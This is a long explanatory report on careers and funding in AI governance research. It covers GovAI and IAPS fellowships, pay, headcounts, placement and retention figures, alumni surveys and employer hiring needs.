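# Career pathways and funding for AI governance researchers

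## AI governance research as a job

AI governance research studies the rules, institutions and practices that governments, companies and international bodies use, or could use, to manage artificial intelligence. It draws on law, economics, political science, security studies and computer science. Technical AI safety research studies how to make a model behave as its developers intend and how to test whether it does. The two fields overlap, since anyone who drafts a rule about testing needs to know what tests can detect. But a lawyer or an economist who has never trained a model can make a career in governance research.

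Employers also use "AI governance" to describe compliance work. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of American job advertisements for privacy staff, found that companies often add "AI governance" duties to existing privacy posts. People in these posts mostly check that the company's own use of AI complies with the law and internal policy. Anyone who searches job boards for "AI governance" will probably find many such jobs.

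### What the researchers produce

AI governance researchers usually write reports for people who have decisions to make. On biological weapons, for example, AI companies test whether their models could help a person make a pathogen, but a minister cannot tell from a test score how worried to be. Luca Righetti, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent institute about ten years old, worked out a way to get from the score to the risk, using a simple model built from historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the result. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.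 That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies an average toll of roughly 1.4 million per epidemic. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty. Readers who disagree with the estimate can see which input to dispute.

Other questions are more mundane, such as why American cloud companies have been looking at sites for data centres in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI researchers compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre there and in the United States and found the totals similar, so something other than cost probably explains the interest. They called the estimate provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates and the model ignored the time it takes to connect one to the grid.

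Some of the work has to be fast. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, its proposal for regulating the most capable models in the United States. Within sixteen days, Khan (2026) had reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which was intended for Congress. Other work is slower. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026), four of them gathered the rules in twenty jurisdictions, and a dozen or more outside specialists helped check the entries. The project was part of a summer cohort at Arcadia Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, so this kind of research can also serve as an apprenticeship.

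Demand for particular skills can shift within a few years. In 2023, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed auditing AI companies as a type of governance work in which it knew of few openings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a research paper published in January 2026, then proposed in detail how independent experts would inspect a company's confidential information and report at one of four levels of assurance. It compares this to what auditors already do in other industries. In July, Illinois passed a law under which auditors check AI companies against the companies' own safety promises, and in November, Massachusetts legislators were negotiating a stricter one. By then, there were too few people with the right skills to staff a demanding audit regime, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*.

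It is hard to tell how much of this research changes anything. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives one example of success. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, began work on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and later testified to Congress on controls for hardware. The guide also cites several experts who warn that a lot of governance research may prove useless, and one success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence against that warning. Even when a policy passes, it is usually unclear whether a given paper made the difference, or whether the policy was any good.

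### Who pays for it

Institutes and think tanks are the most visible employers. GovAI relies on donors, while RAND, a much larger and older research organisation, also does contract work for American federal agencies. Universities host centres such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose April 2026 publications included one on verifying how chips are made and another on the role of investors. Governments hire researchers directly, for instance at the UK AI Security Institute and at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models for national security risks. Government researchers work close to decisions, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover, and most federal roles require citizenship.

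AI companies also have governance and policy teams, and they can pay more than other employers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which covers AI researchers in general, reports that those who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65% fewer papers a year, while their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Governance researchers may differ, since they are a small and unusual part of that group, but industry does attract them. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar of Stanford, Frazier (2026) describes friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities and fears that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build.

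### How many there are

The most recent count, from September 2025, put the field at about 500 people, compared with about 600 in technical AI safety. The exact total was 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations. The list of organisations came from web searches and an AI research tool, and the staff numbers are estimates based on each organisation's website and a guess at the share of staff who work on AI safety. An estimate for 2022 was 100, but part of the increase may come from a longer list of organisations rather than new people.

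Fewer than 489 people at those 45 organisations are researchers. The count covers everyone on the non-technical side, including 79 people at groups that the list classes as advocacy. The largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50 people. GovAI is listed with 40, but its own annual report gives a research team of 17. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, and one researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on questions specific to highly advanced AI.

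The figure is too low as a count of the whole field. The list includes ten people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but omits Anthropic, RAND, the Oxford initiative and the Institute for Law and AI. It also omits academics in ordinary faculty posts, such as law professors who write about AI liability. As a rough cross-check, more than 300 people had labeled their Google Scholar profiles "AI governance" in 2025, up from 45 in 2022. The evidence is more than a year old and supports only a rough estimate of a few hundred full-time researchers and many part-timers.

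### Career stages

Students have time, and sometimes a stipend, but seldom a supervisor who knows the subject. They need supervision for their first research project, and 80,000 Hours considers prior research experience the most important qualification for research posts. Its guide advises people who work alone to stop after a month or so if the feedback is poor and they are making little progress.

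New entrants who have finished a degree or a first project need both an income and a mentor. Short fellowships are designed to provide both, paying entrants to work on a supervised project for roughly two to four months. When the fellowship ends, they need to find a job.

Established researchers can run a project without help, but they lack permanent positions. GovAI's *Research Fellow* advertisement requires a demonstrated ability to produce influential research and offers a two-year contract that may be renewed. The annual report describes these posts as "more permanent" in comparison with the one-year visits that often precede them.

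People who move into AI governance mid-career come from law, the civil service, chip engineering or information security, and already have the expertise that institutes find hard to recruit. Their main obstacle is money, since retraining or a long job search means months without a salary. Transition grants are meant to fill this gap by paying individuals while they study, work unpaid or look for a job.

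Senior leads are short of time. They set the research agenda, supervise everyone else, and answer requests for advice from officials and companies, which GovAI says grew in 2025. People can reach this level quickly. John Halstead went from visiting scholar at GovAI to research fellow, and by the time of the annual report was leading the team that studies threats from AI models. Such quick promotion suggests that few experienced people are available to supervise others.

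### Entrants and leavers

All these stages feed one pool, and simple bookkeeping governs its size:

next year's pool = this year's pool + entrants − leavers

Suppose the field has 500 researchers, and each year 100 people enter and 20% of researchers leave. That is 100 departures, so the field stays at 500. If only 10% left, there would be 50 departures and the field would grow to 550 the next year. Recruiting 50 more people while 20% still left would also bring it to 550.

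After the first year, the two remedies produce pools of different sizes. With 100 entrants a year and 10% leaving, the pool reaches about 705 after five years and levels off at 1,000, when departures equal the yearly intake. With 150 entrants and 20% leaving, it reaches about 668 after five years and levels off at 750. People stay an average of ten years in the first pool and five in the second, so the first has more people experienced enough to supervise. This experience matters because research capacity means the number of people able and paid to do this research, together with their skill, seniority and freedom to publish.

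Actual entry and leaving rates are harder to estimate. The 2025 headcount doesn't record departures, so it can't be used to calculate a leaving rate. "Entrant" has to mean someone who takes up a paid post, because training programmes produce far more alumni than the number who do so. A rough guess from April 2026 is that governance fellowships produce several hundred alumni a year, close to the size of the field. "Leaver" is also ambiguous, because a professor who joins an AI company's policy team may still do governance research, and so remain in the pool, but publish much less of it.

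### Placement rate, retention and added effect

Standard measures of success for programmes that bring people into the field include placement rate and retention. The placement rate is the share of participants who obtain a post, either during the programme or after it. Wildeford (2025), in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, advertised the Horizon Fellowship as having a "100% placement rate" at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Because the fellowship consists of working in such an office, the figure means that every fellow found a host, but it doesn't show where they worked afterwards. Programmes can track this with retention, the share of participants still in the field, or in government, after a stated time.

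Neither number measures the added effect, which is the difference between what participants did and what they would have done without the programme. In two more invented cases, Programme A picks 20 people from 1,000 applicants, and Programme B takes 20 people who have few other ways into the field. Two years later, 18 of A's participants work in the field, but they were outstanding candidates and 17 would have done so anyway. Ten of B's participants stay in the field, of whom two would have managed without the programme. A therefore has 90% retention but has added one researcher, while B has 50% retention and has added eight.

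Crediting A with its 18 alumni ignores selection bias, because the people chosen differed from other people before the programme began. The more selective a programme is, the better its alumni will look and the less their careers show about its effect. The same problem applies to senior appointments. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 people who had overseen AI at American federal agencies and found that the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had.

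Nobody can observe the same person with and without a fellowship, so evaluators need a comparison group. The natural choice is finalists, who reached the last stage of selection but did not take part, and researchers have made this comparison for fellows in government. If 90% of fellows and 80% of finalists end up in the field, the programme's effect is probably nearer ten percentage points than ninety. The ten-point gap may still overstate the effect, because the selectors preferred the fellows for some reason, or understate it if some finalists joined a rival programme.

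A fellowship can help a participant get a job without increasing the number of researchers in the field. If an institute has one vacancy and hires a fellow instead of the runner-up, the field has the same number of researchers either way, though the fellow may be better at the job. The number grows only if someone funds another post.

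## Short fellowships and year-long posts at GovAI

GovAI trains beginners and employs experienced researchers. People usually start with the Seasonal Fellowship, which lasts twelve weeks and takes place in London or Washington. The next steps are a year-long post as a Research Scholar and then a two-year contract as a Research Fellow. Each step requires a new application in competition with outsiders, and experienced researchers can apply directly for the later posts.

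### Getting in

Applications for the GovAI fellowship starting in January 2027 were due by 12 July 2026. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, selection has three rounds. Candidates first send a written application, and some then take an automated abstract reasoning test that lasts about 20 minutes. In August, GovAI invites the more promising candidates to a paid, remote work test. Interviews and reference checks follow in September, and decisions in October. Applicants need something else to live on during the six months between the deadline and the first day.

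GovAI has no strict degree requirements, but it expects the strongest candidates to have some relevant graduate study, research experience or policy work. Past fellows include lawyers, software engineers, journalists and senior officials. The work test is probably the best chance for someone whose CV has little to do with AI, since it lets GovAI judge a piece of their work.

GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted at most 81 fellows, or about one for every 220 applications. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 3,000 hours, which may be why the first round includes an automated test. GovAI now advertises an acceptance rate of 0.5% for London, and its *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives 0.2% for Washington. An online form is easy to submit, so many applicants must have had little chance, but GovAI evidently thinks some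 of those it rejects are worth training. Its *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from September 2026, describes a role designing new routes into the field, including for "promising candidates we currently turn away".

### Twelve weeks on one project

Fellows spend the first two weeks choosing a project and the other ten carrying it out. A supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network comments on the substance of the work. A research manager meets each fellow weekly, keeps the project on schedule and helps them look for a job afterwards. In London, each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows in a cohort of 40 to 50, according to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. In Washington, each manager has about ten fellows in a cohort of about 20. GovAI also runs seminars, question sessions with experts and meetings where fellows comment on each other's unfinished work.

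Fellows on the research track choose their own topic and write a report, article or blog post about it. Michael Bennett, who had spent a decade as a political philosopher, used the winter 2026 fellowship to study how AI's disruption of the British labour market might affect politics. He is now a research manager on the same programme, according to his GovAI staff page, *Michael Bennett*.

The applied track, available only in London, is for people who want to work in the field without making research their main job. GovAI or a partner organisation proposes the project. Partners in summer 2026 included the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as running a series of events, planning an AI safety organisation's outreach and designing training for policymakers.

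GovAI introduced the applied track in 2026 because employers increasingly wanted operations and communications staff, research managers and people who deal with policymakers. GovAI expects its researchers to do their own policy engagement, so it directs anyone who wants to do policy research, or to present it to officials, to the research track. The applied track can still add to research capacity indirectly. For instance, a good research manager may free a supervisor to take on another fellow.

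### Pay and conditions

London fellows receive £12,000 and Washington fellows $21,000, equivalent to £52,000 and $91,000 a year. Both groups also get a desk, weekday lunches, and help with travel costs. GovAI doesn't list housing among the benefits, so anyone who moves will spend much of the money on rent.

GovAI sponsors three-month work visas for London, but its Washington fellowship is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States. The *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* invites applications from promising undergraduates and may let think-tank researchers, government staff and other professionals in the city participate part-time. Another option for American policy professionals who can spare only five hours a week is a free evening course, which ran for 12 weeks in autumn 2026.

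The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a fellowship of the same length. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lists the terms for early 2027.

| | GovAI, London | GovAI, Washington | IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places per cohort | 40–50 | About 20 | Up to 45 |
| Pay for three months | £12,000 | $21,000 | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in Washington or London |
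| Where | In person | In person | Washington, London or remote, after two weeks together in Washington |
| Work visa | Yes, for three months | No | No |
| Choice of project | Fellow's own (research track) or proposed by a host (applied track) | Fellow's own | Usually part of the supervisor's existing work |

GovAI and IAPS both pay ordinary fellows in Washington $21,000. In London, IAPS pays more than GovAI, because its $21,000 is worth about £15,500, but someone without the right to work in Britain can only take the GovAI place there. They could instead do most of the IAPS fellowship from home if IAPS can legally hire in their country and they can get a visa for the first two weeks.

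IAPS also lets its fellows apply for an extension, and more than half of the last cohort stayed on for another four to twelve weeks. IAPS doesn't give the reasons, but some may have needed the time to finish a project and others to find a job. A few people do both the GovAI and IAPS fellowships. Calvin Duff, listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. He then went to GovAI, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, before moving to IAPS as a senior fellow. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 12 of the 118 GovAI alumni in its dataset had gone on to another fellowship.

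### Scholars and Research Fellows

GovAI's *Research Scholar* again sets no educational requirements. Scholars have wide freedom in how they spend the year and can publish research, advise policymakers or start an organisation. They meet a supervisor every week or two and have a separate mentor. They earn a normal salary, typically £75,000 to £95,000 in London or $100,000 to $150,000 in Washington.

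Some researchers go on secondment, working temporarily for another employer while keeping their post at GovAI. Recent destinations include the British government's technology department and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, where two people supported the unit that studies long-term trends. On secondment, researchers can see how officials use research, which is hard to do from a think tank.

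The scholar's contract lasts twelve months and GovAI doesn't renew it. Anyone who wants to stay has to apply for a longer-term post such as Research Fellow, which pays £84,000 to £103,500 in London or $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington. Research Fellow candidates submit a detailed research agenda for their first two years. GovAI also expects Research Fellows to supervise junior researchers, including those on the seasonal fellowship.

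The timing of these steps can leave people without an income. GovAI opened the 2026 round for Research Scholars at the end of July. If it keeps to the same calendar, a fellow who finishes on 9 April 2027 will have to wait more than three months before applying. A foreign fellow on a three-month visa would also need another sponsor to stay in Britain.

### Results for 2025

GovAI hosted a record number of fellows in 2025, though its annual report gives two totals. The director's note gives 74 people in the full-time fellowship, and the section on talent development gives 81 seasonal fellows. The lower figure may leave out part-timers, but GovAI doesn't explain the difference. Even 74 would be about twice the 2024 intake, which was 36 when calculated from the growth rate in the same report.

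GovAI also took on 11 new Research Scholars in 2025 and supported 15 in all. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. It offered three former scholars, Matthew van der Merwe, Sophie Williams and John Halstead, more permanent posts as Research Fellows.

About 60% of fellowship alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary jobs or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. Fellows from 2025 went to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation. Scholars moved to the AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI doesn't say how many people went to each employer.

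The 60% figure can't describe the 2025 fellows, because none of them had been out for a year when GovAI published it. It must come from earlier, smaller cohorts, but GovAI doesn't give their size or the number of alumni it traced. GovAI also doesn't report how many seasonal fellows became Research Scholars, how many of the 60% do research, or how many were still in the field after two or three years. It reports nothing on finalists, though it could probably follow them up, since it has their work tests and interviews on file and has recently built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers.

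The only estimates of how much difference the fellowship made come from the participants themselves. About 90% report that it was much more valuable for their long-term career than what they would otherwise have done. In the latest alumni survey, respondents thought their time at GovAI had raised their future impact in the field by around 40%. They had to guess what their impact would have been otherwise, and GovAI doesn't publish the survey's response rate. A 40% gain would be remarkable for a programme that usually lasted three months, but it also implies that, by the alumni's own estimate, roughly 70% of their impact (100 units out of every 140) would have happened without GovAI.

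Fellows leave with a project that an expert has criticised and two people who have watched them work for twelve weeks and can vouch for them. GovAI also recommends candidates to organisations that ask, which must help people without a degree or contacts in the field. Bennett's move from philosophy is an example, though not all the credit belongs to GovAI, because he had already held a research fellowship on another programme in 2025.

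### Many short places, few lasting posts

GovAI now describes its fellowship as two intakes a year, each of 60 to 70 people across both cities. That would make 120 to 140 fellows a year, compared with 36 in 2024, though the Washington cohort can fall short of its target size. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows. GovAI has far fewer longer posts. In November 2026, its *Team* page listed 16 scholars, including one senior scholar, and about ten researchers in longer-term posts. Even if GovAI filled every scholar post with its own fellows, it would have room for about one in eight of them.

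Promotion from scholar to Research Fellow is also uncommon. Of the 11 new scholars in the 2025 annual report, three were still scholars in November 2026 and none had become a Research Fellow. Some may have preferred to leave. Amelia Michael, who wrote the study of data centres in the Emirates, now researches robotics policy at another institute. But GovAI had only three Research Fellows, including Williams and van der Merwe, whom it had promoted in 2025. Halstead had become Director of Research.

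At 2027 rates, paying 90 fellows in London and 40 in Washington would cost GovAI about $2.3 million a year, before office space, research managers and the selection process. The same sum could instead cover the salaries of about 18 scholars in Washington. Outsiders can't work out the full cost per fellow because GovAI doesn't report the fellowship's share of its total spending, which was $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice the 2024 figure. Whether 130 short places are more valuable than 18 year-long ones depends on how much difference the fellowship makes, which GovAI hasn't measured.

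More money would not quickly produce more supervisors. With a full intake of fellows plus the current scholars, about 80 people would need supervision at once. If GovAI's ten or so longer-term researchers each took three, about 50 would still depend on the outside network, whose members have jobs of their own. Extra research managers help with deadlines and job applications, but the supervisor has the main responsibility for feedback on the work.

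GovAI names research supervisors first among the experienced people the field most needs, and it may pilot a programme for senior visitors. Most newcomers need several years of research before they can supervise others, so the large cohorts of 2025 and 2026 will initially add more to the demand for supervision than to the supply.

### The complaint of 2023

In May 2023, people in an online discussion of the "AI strategy career pipeline" ("AI strategy" then covered much of what is now called governance research) complained that beginners had nowhere to start. Three organisations that might have run summer research programmes had none planned that year, job openings seemed as scarce as ever, and the main introductory course on governance hadn't run for a while. The person who started the discussion put this down partly to money and mentoring, but mostly to organisations not making beginners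 a priority or giving anyone the job of noticing the gap. Others thought funding was the critical obstacle, or pointed to existing fellowships in Washington.

GovAI's expansion resolves the concern about places for beginners. GovAI has a team whose main job is to select and look after them, and IAPS offers dozens more places. The concern about mentoring still holds, for the reasons above.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. If 60% of earlier fellows found longer-term roles within a year, the field had room for most of them. Maintaining that rate with 130 fellows a year would require 78 longer-term roles annually, which is a lot for a field of roughly 500 people, especially when graduates of other programmes want the same jobs. Some vacancies will come from people leaving, and some fellows already have an employer to return to, but the rate may still fall as cohorts grow.

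### Paying people to found new employers

GovAI is trying to increase the number of employers through its newer entrepreneur-in-residence post. The holder gets a salary for a year, typically £70,000 to £113,500 in London or $80,000 to $180,000 in Washington, and about $150,000 in seed funding from GovAI's partner funders. In *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, GovAI also promises regular sessions with senior staff and introductions to funders and possible co-founders. GovAI takes no stake in what the person builds. It can't sponsor a visa, because the job is to set up the holder's own organisation.

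Applicants may bring their own idea or start from GovAI's list. One proposal is an organisation that would place AI specialists in governments outside the United States. Another would test models slightly less capable than the leading ones, since many existing evaluators turn this work down because they lack capacity. Either could employ some of the people who now finish a fellowship without finding a post.

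The new post gives founders a year to test whether an idea works, and GovAI considers a deliberate decision not to launch an acceptable result. Alumni of GovAI's other programmes have already founded organisations without this support, including the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety and has since hired from the fellowship.

The $150,000 in seed money is small for an employer, though. It would cover one well-paid scholar's salary in Washington for a year, so a new organisation would need other backers almost at once. The organisation would also need someone senior to direct the research, and would have to recruit from the small group of people who supervise the fellows.

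## Where fellows go and which posts stay unfilled

GovAI's alumni compete for jobs with graduates of many other programmes. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field and expected research fellowships, mostly technical ones, to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is about twice the entire workforce in technical AI safety and AI governance, which the September 2025 count put at about 1,100 people. Yet employers say some posts are very hard to fill.

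### Nine fellowships, 647 people

Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows by hand to find out where graduates go, and recorded which other fellowships they had done. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of how 17 programmes evaluate themselves, calls this the largest alumni dataset in the field.

The nine programmes differ considerably. MATS mostly trains technical safety researchers, and ERA, Pivotal, GovAI and IAPS also focus on research. PIBBSS looks for people at doctoral level. Talos, which works on policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, put more emphasis on placing their fellows in jobs. Clay chose programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job, though he admits the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

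| Fellowship | Profiles | Did one before | Did one after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15% | 7% | 21% |
| GovAI | 118 | 13% | 10% | 20% |
| ERA | 84 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| Talos | 62 | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| Apart | 52 | 12% | 17% | 21% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16% | 10% | 26% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33% | 0% | 33% |

Across all nine programmes, 139 people (21.5%) did at least one other fellowship. Eighty of them had done one before and 72 (11.1% of the total) did one afterwards. The profiles in the table add up to 665 rather than 647, presumably because some people attended two of the nine. The IAPS percentages are based on only 12 people, so they mean very little.

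Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This figure is much rougher than the fellowship counts because he used AI tools to extract people's jobs and then judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each job belonged to the field. He estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may be making models more capable, as three alumni reported doing in an earlier MATS survey.

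The dataset probably overstates the share of alumni who work in the field, because it includes only people who mention the fellowship on their profile. Clay estimates that a third to a half of alumni do. Someone who has left the field has less reason to mention it, although some senior people may remove it to avoid messages from strangers. If 80% of the people he found work in the field but only half of the others do, the share among all alumni is between 60% and 65%.

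### A second fellowship

One in nine of these people did another fellowship afterwards, which Clay thought inefficient. If all nine programmes prepare people for a job, a second fellowship suggests that the first didn't prepare the fellow fully, and the place could have gone to a newcomer. At GovAI, about one place in eight went to someone who had already done a fellowship elsewhere.

But a fellowship also pays for a supervised career change, and some people need six months for that rather than three. Undergraduates often do several internships before getting a permanent job offer. The programmes may also be less alike than Clay assumed. At least one person who had applied to several thought MATS and GovAI expected more experience than ERA, Pivotal or Talos.

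If people are moving up through stages, most moves between fellowships should go in one direction. This is true at two of the programmes. ERA alumni were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while at MATS the pattern was the reverse. Clay also found 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI, and no other pair had more. He doesn't give their direction, but only eight ERA alumni had done any fellowship beforehand, so at least five of the moves must have been from ERA to GovAI.

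Claire Dennis took a similar route, though into a longer post. She joined ERA in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs and studied what role the United Nations could play in governing AI. She later became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* presents her and 26 others, out of more than 200 fellows, as successes, so her case doesn't show how often this route works.

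Talos fits the idea of stages less well. Nearly a third of its alumni did another fellowship, almost as many before Talos as after. GovAI alumni were also split fairly evenly between doing another fellowship before and after, despite the programme's reputation as more senior. Chains of three or more fellowships seem rare, since only about a dozen people in the dataset did fellowships both before and after the one in question.

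The true repetition rate is probably higher than 21.5%, because the dataset includes people who were still on a fellowship and had not had time to start another, and because fellows often leave the less competitive programmes off their profiles. The data can't show why people do another fellowship. Someone who needs more supervision may gain a lot from a second one. Someone who mainly needs an income while looking for work would be better off with a transition grant, which would also free a supervisor for someone else.

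### What MATS alumni report

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It reported the results in an unsigned analysis in May 2026, while redesigning how it selects fellows (MATS, 2026). MATS was therefore assessing its own programme, though it warns that the survey gives an upper bound on the programme's effect.

The detailed results cover 106 respondents from the fourth cohort onwards. Across the cohorts combined, about 64% had published something since MATS and 46% had received funding. Among the 43 people from the fourth to sixth cohorts, 77% had been funded, compared with 25% of the 63 from the seventh and eighth. The later cohorts had had less time to apply for funding, and the analysis counted a blank answer as a no, so the gap doesn't mean that funding was becoming scarcer.

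The employment figures are harder to believe. The table in MATS's analysis implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies, including all 18 people from the latest cohort. The categories could overlap, but the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organisations, and Clay found most alumni at non-profits. The answers may have been miscoded.

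MATS's advertised figures are probably a better guide, though it doesn't show how it calculated them. In spring 2026, MATS said 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. It now gives 75% for those who finished before 2026. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a post, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the programme has become less successful.

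Alumni also reported in the survey what they had gained from MATS. They mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. According to the analysis, connections and credentials mattered more than skill. Skill was the most common single answer, so this holds only if the CV, connections and references are counted together, for a total of 75 mentions. Better skills add directly to research capacity, while a better CV may only help one candidate beat another to the same job.

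#### Who answers a survey

People chose whether to answer, and those with good news are more likely to reply. The 123 respondents were a little over a quarter of the 446 alumni MATS reported around that time. Suppose that 300 of the 446, or 67%, still worked in the field. If 35% of them answered but only 12% of the others did, MATS would receive about 122 replies, and 86% of them would come from people in the field. These response rates are invented, but a gap of that size would make a decent result look outstanding.

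The survey results don't separate governance from technical alumni. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports on a later cohort, summer 2026, in which 584 of about 2,200 applicants applied to the policy or technical governance tracks. Mentors ranked 39 of the 584 as people they might take, and MATS made about 120 offers across all tracks. Governance applicants were a minority, so the alumni figures mostly describe technical researchers.

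The closest figures for governance come from GovAI and Talos. About 60% of GovAI alumni had a longer-term role in the field a year later. According to the audit of 17 programmes, Talos claimed a 70% success rate, or 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations. MATS's percentage is higher than either, but this doesn't show that governance jobs are harder to get, because MATS counts people working anywhere in AI safety or security, while GovAI counts only longer-term roles in governance.

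None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. The audit also cites an earlier MATS survey in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get strong candidates into the field faster, whether or not they would eventually have found a job without it. Getting a good researcher into the field six months sooner is useful, but it adds much less capacity than bringing in someone who would never have entered.

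### What employers are short of

John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, and MATS published his findings in 2026. The employers included AI companies, think tanks, non-profits, safety businesses and government bodies, but he doesn't name them. He concentrated on technical safety and held fewer interviews about governance, but he doesn't say how many.

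The technical employers had plenty of promising junior candidates but, like GovAI, too few senior researchers to supervise them. They therefore looked for people who could already work independently. They also wanted candidates who had worked with someone the employer trusted, since a bad hire would take up scarce supervision time.

Fellowships therefore also serve as long job interviews. Some employers found three months too short to tell which fellows could work independently and which had done well because of close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but leave little time for research. A single programme could hardly satisfy both groups. Teichman suggests that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, because employers learn little from ordinary academic references.

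Governance employers described a different gap. Many candidates with good technical knowledge didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a policy is made. Employers wanted people with direct experience of government who could explain technical matters to non-experts and work with people who disagreed with them. Candidates also had to tolerate slow procedures and partial victories, which are hard to learn about from books.

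Teichman recommends placing governance trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, which he considers far more useful than having them complete a policy project alone. That counts against any fellowship built around a twelve-week paper. The recommendation is probably most relevant to people who want to advise or negotiate. Someone who wants to spend a career estimating the risk of an epidemic still needs to learn how to do research. There were too few governance interviews to show how many jobs of each kind exist.

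Governance posts also have restrictions that good training can't remove. Żurek points out that work on American policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and European Union work usually means Brussels. Some public posts require a security clearance or a particular degree as well as citizenship. Among hundreds of fellowship graduates, only a few may therefore be eligible for a given vacancy.

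#### How well the evidence has aged

Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, interviewed a small number of people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. The interviewees particularly lacked technical researchers who could make a vague question precise enough to answer, and they also needed expertise in computer hardware and information security. Żurek found almost no more recent public information on what governance employers need. Some unpublished data suggested a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators.

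When a reader asked whether the predictions in its 2024 report on hiring had held up, Teichman's team replied that nobody had formally checked, but that the broad types of role still seemed right. The details had changed, however. Technical employers still wanted people who could quickly run experiments for someone else's research programme, but most expected people who could invent new programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine work. The skills employers want may therefore change while a student is still training.

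### The argument for training fewer researchers

Clay argues that the field trains too many of its people for research. In 2025 he counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and thought only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. In a survey he cites, 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety, ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement among the most valuable skills to recruit.

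Clay thinks the imbalance limits who enters the field. Someone who would be an excellent campaigner but only a good researcher fails to get a research fellowship and may give up. Others aim for research because fellowships carry prestige, even though they would be better at something else. Employers prefer former research fellows even for management posts because a fellowship shows commitment to the field, which experienced managers from outside have no equally familiar way to show.

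He gets some support from GovAI, which describes the jobs its applied track prepares people for, such as operations, management and policy engagement, as among the "most in-demand" in the field. High demand alone doesn't show a shortage, because employers may still fill these jobs easily. But GovAI also seems unsure of finding managers with enough experience. In November 2026 its website advertised five non-research posts, some already closed, and for four of them it was open to appointing someone not yet ready for the full role at a more junior level.

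#### Objections

People who had done some hiring disputed parts of Clay's argument. One objected that leadership and policy expertise, which ranked high in the survey, are different from management and communications, and that the field already puts considerable effort into training people for policy. This objection weakens the argument for governance in particular, since placements in government are a route for people who don't want to write papers.

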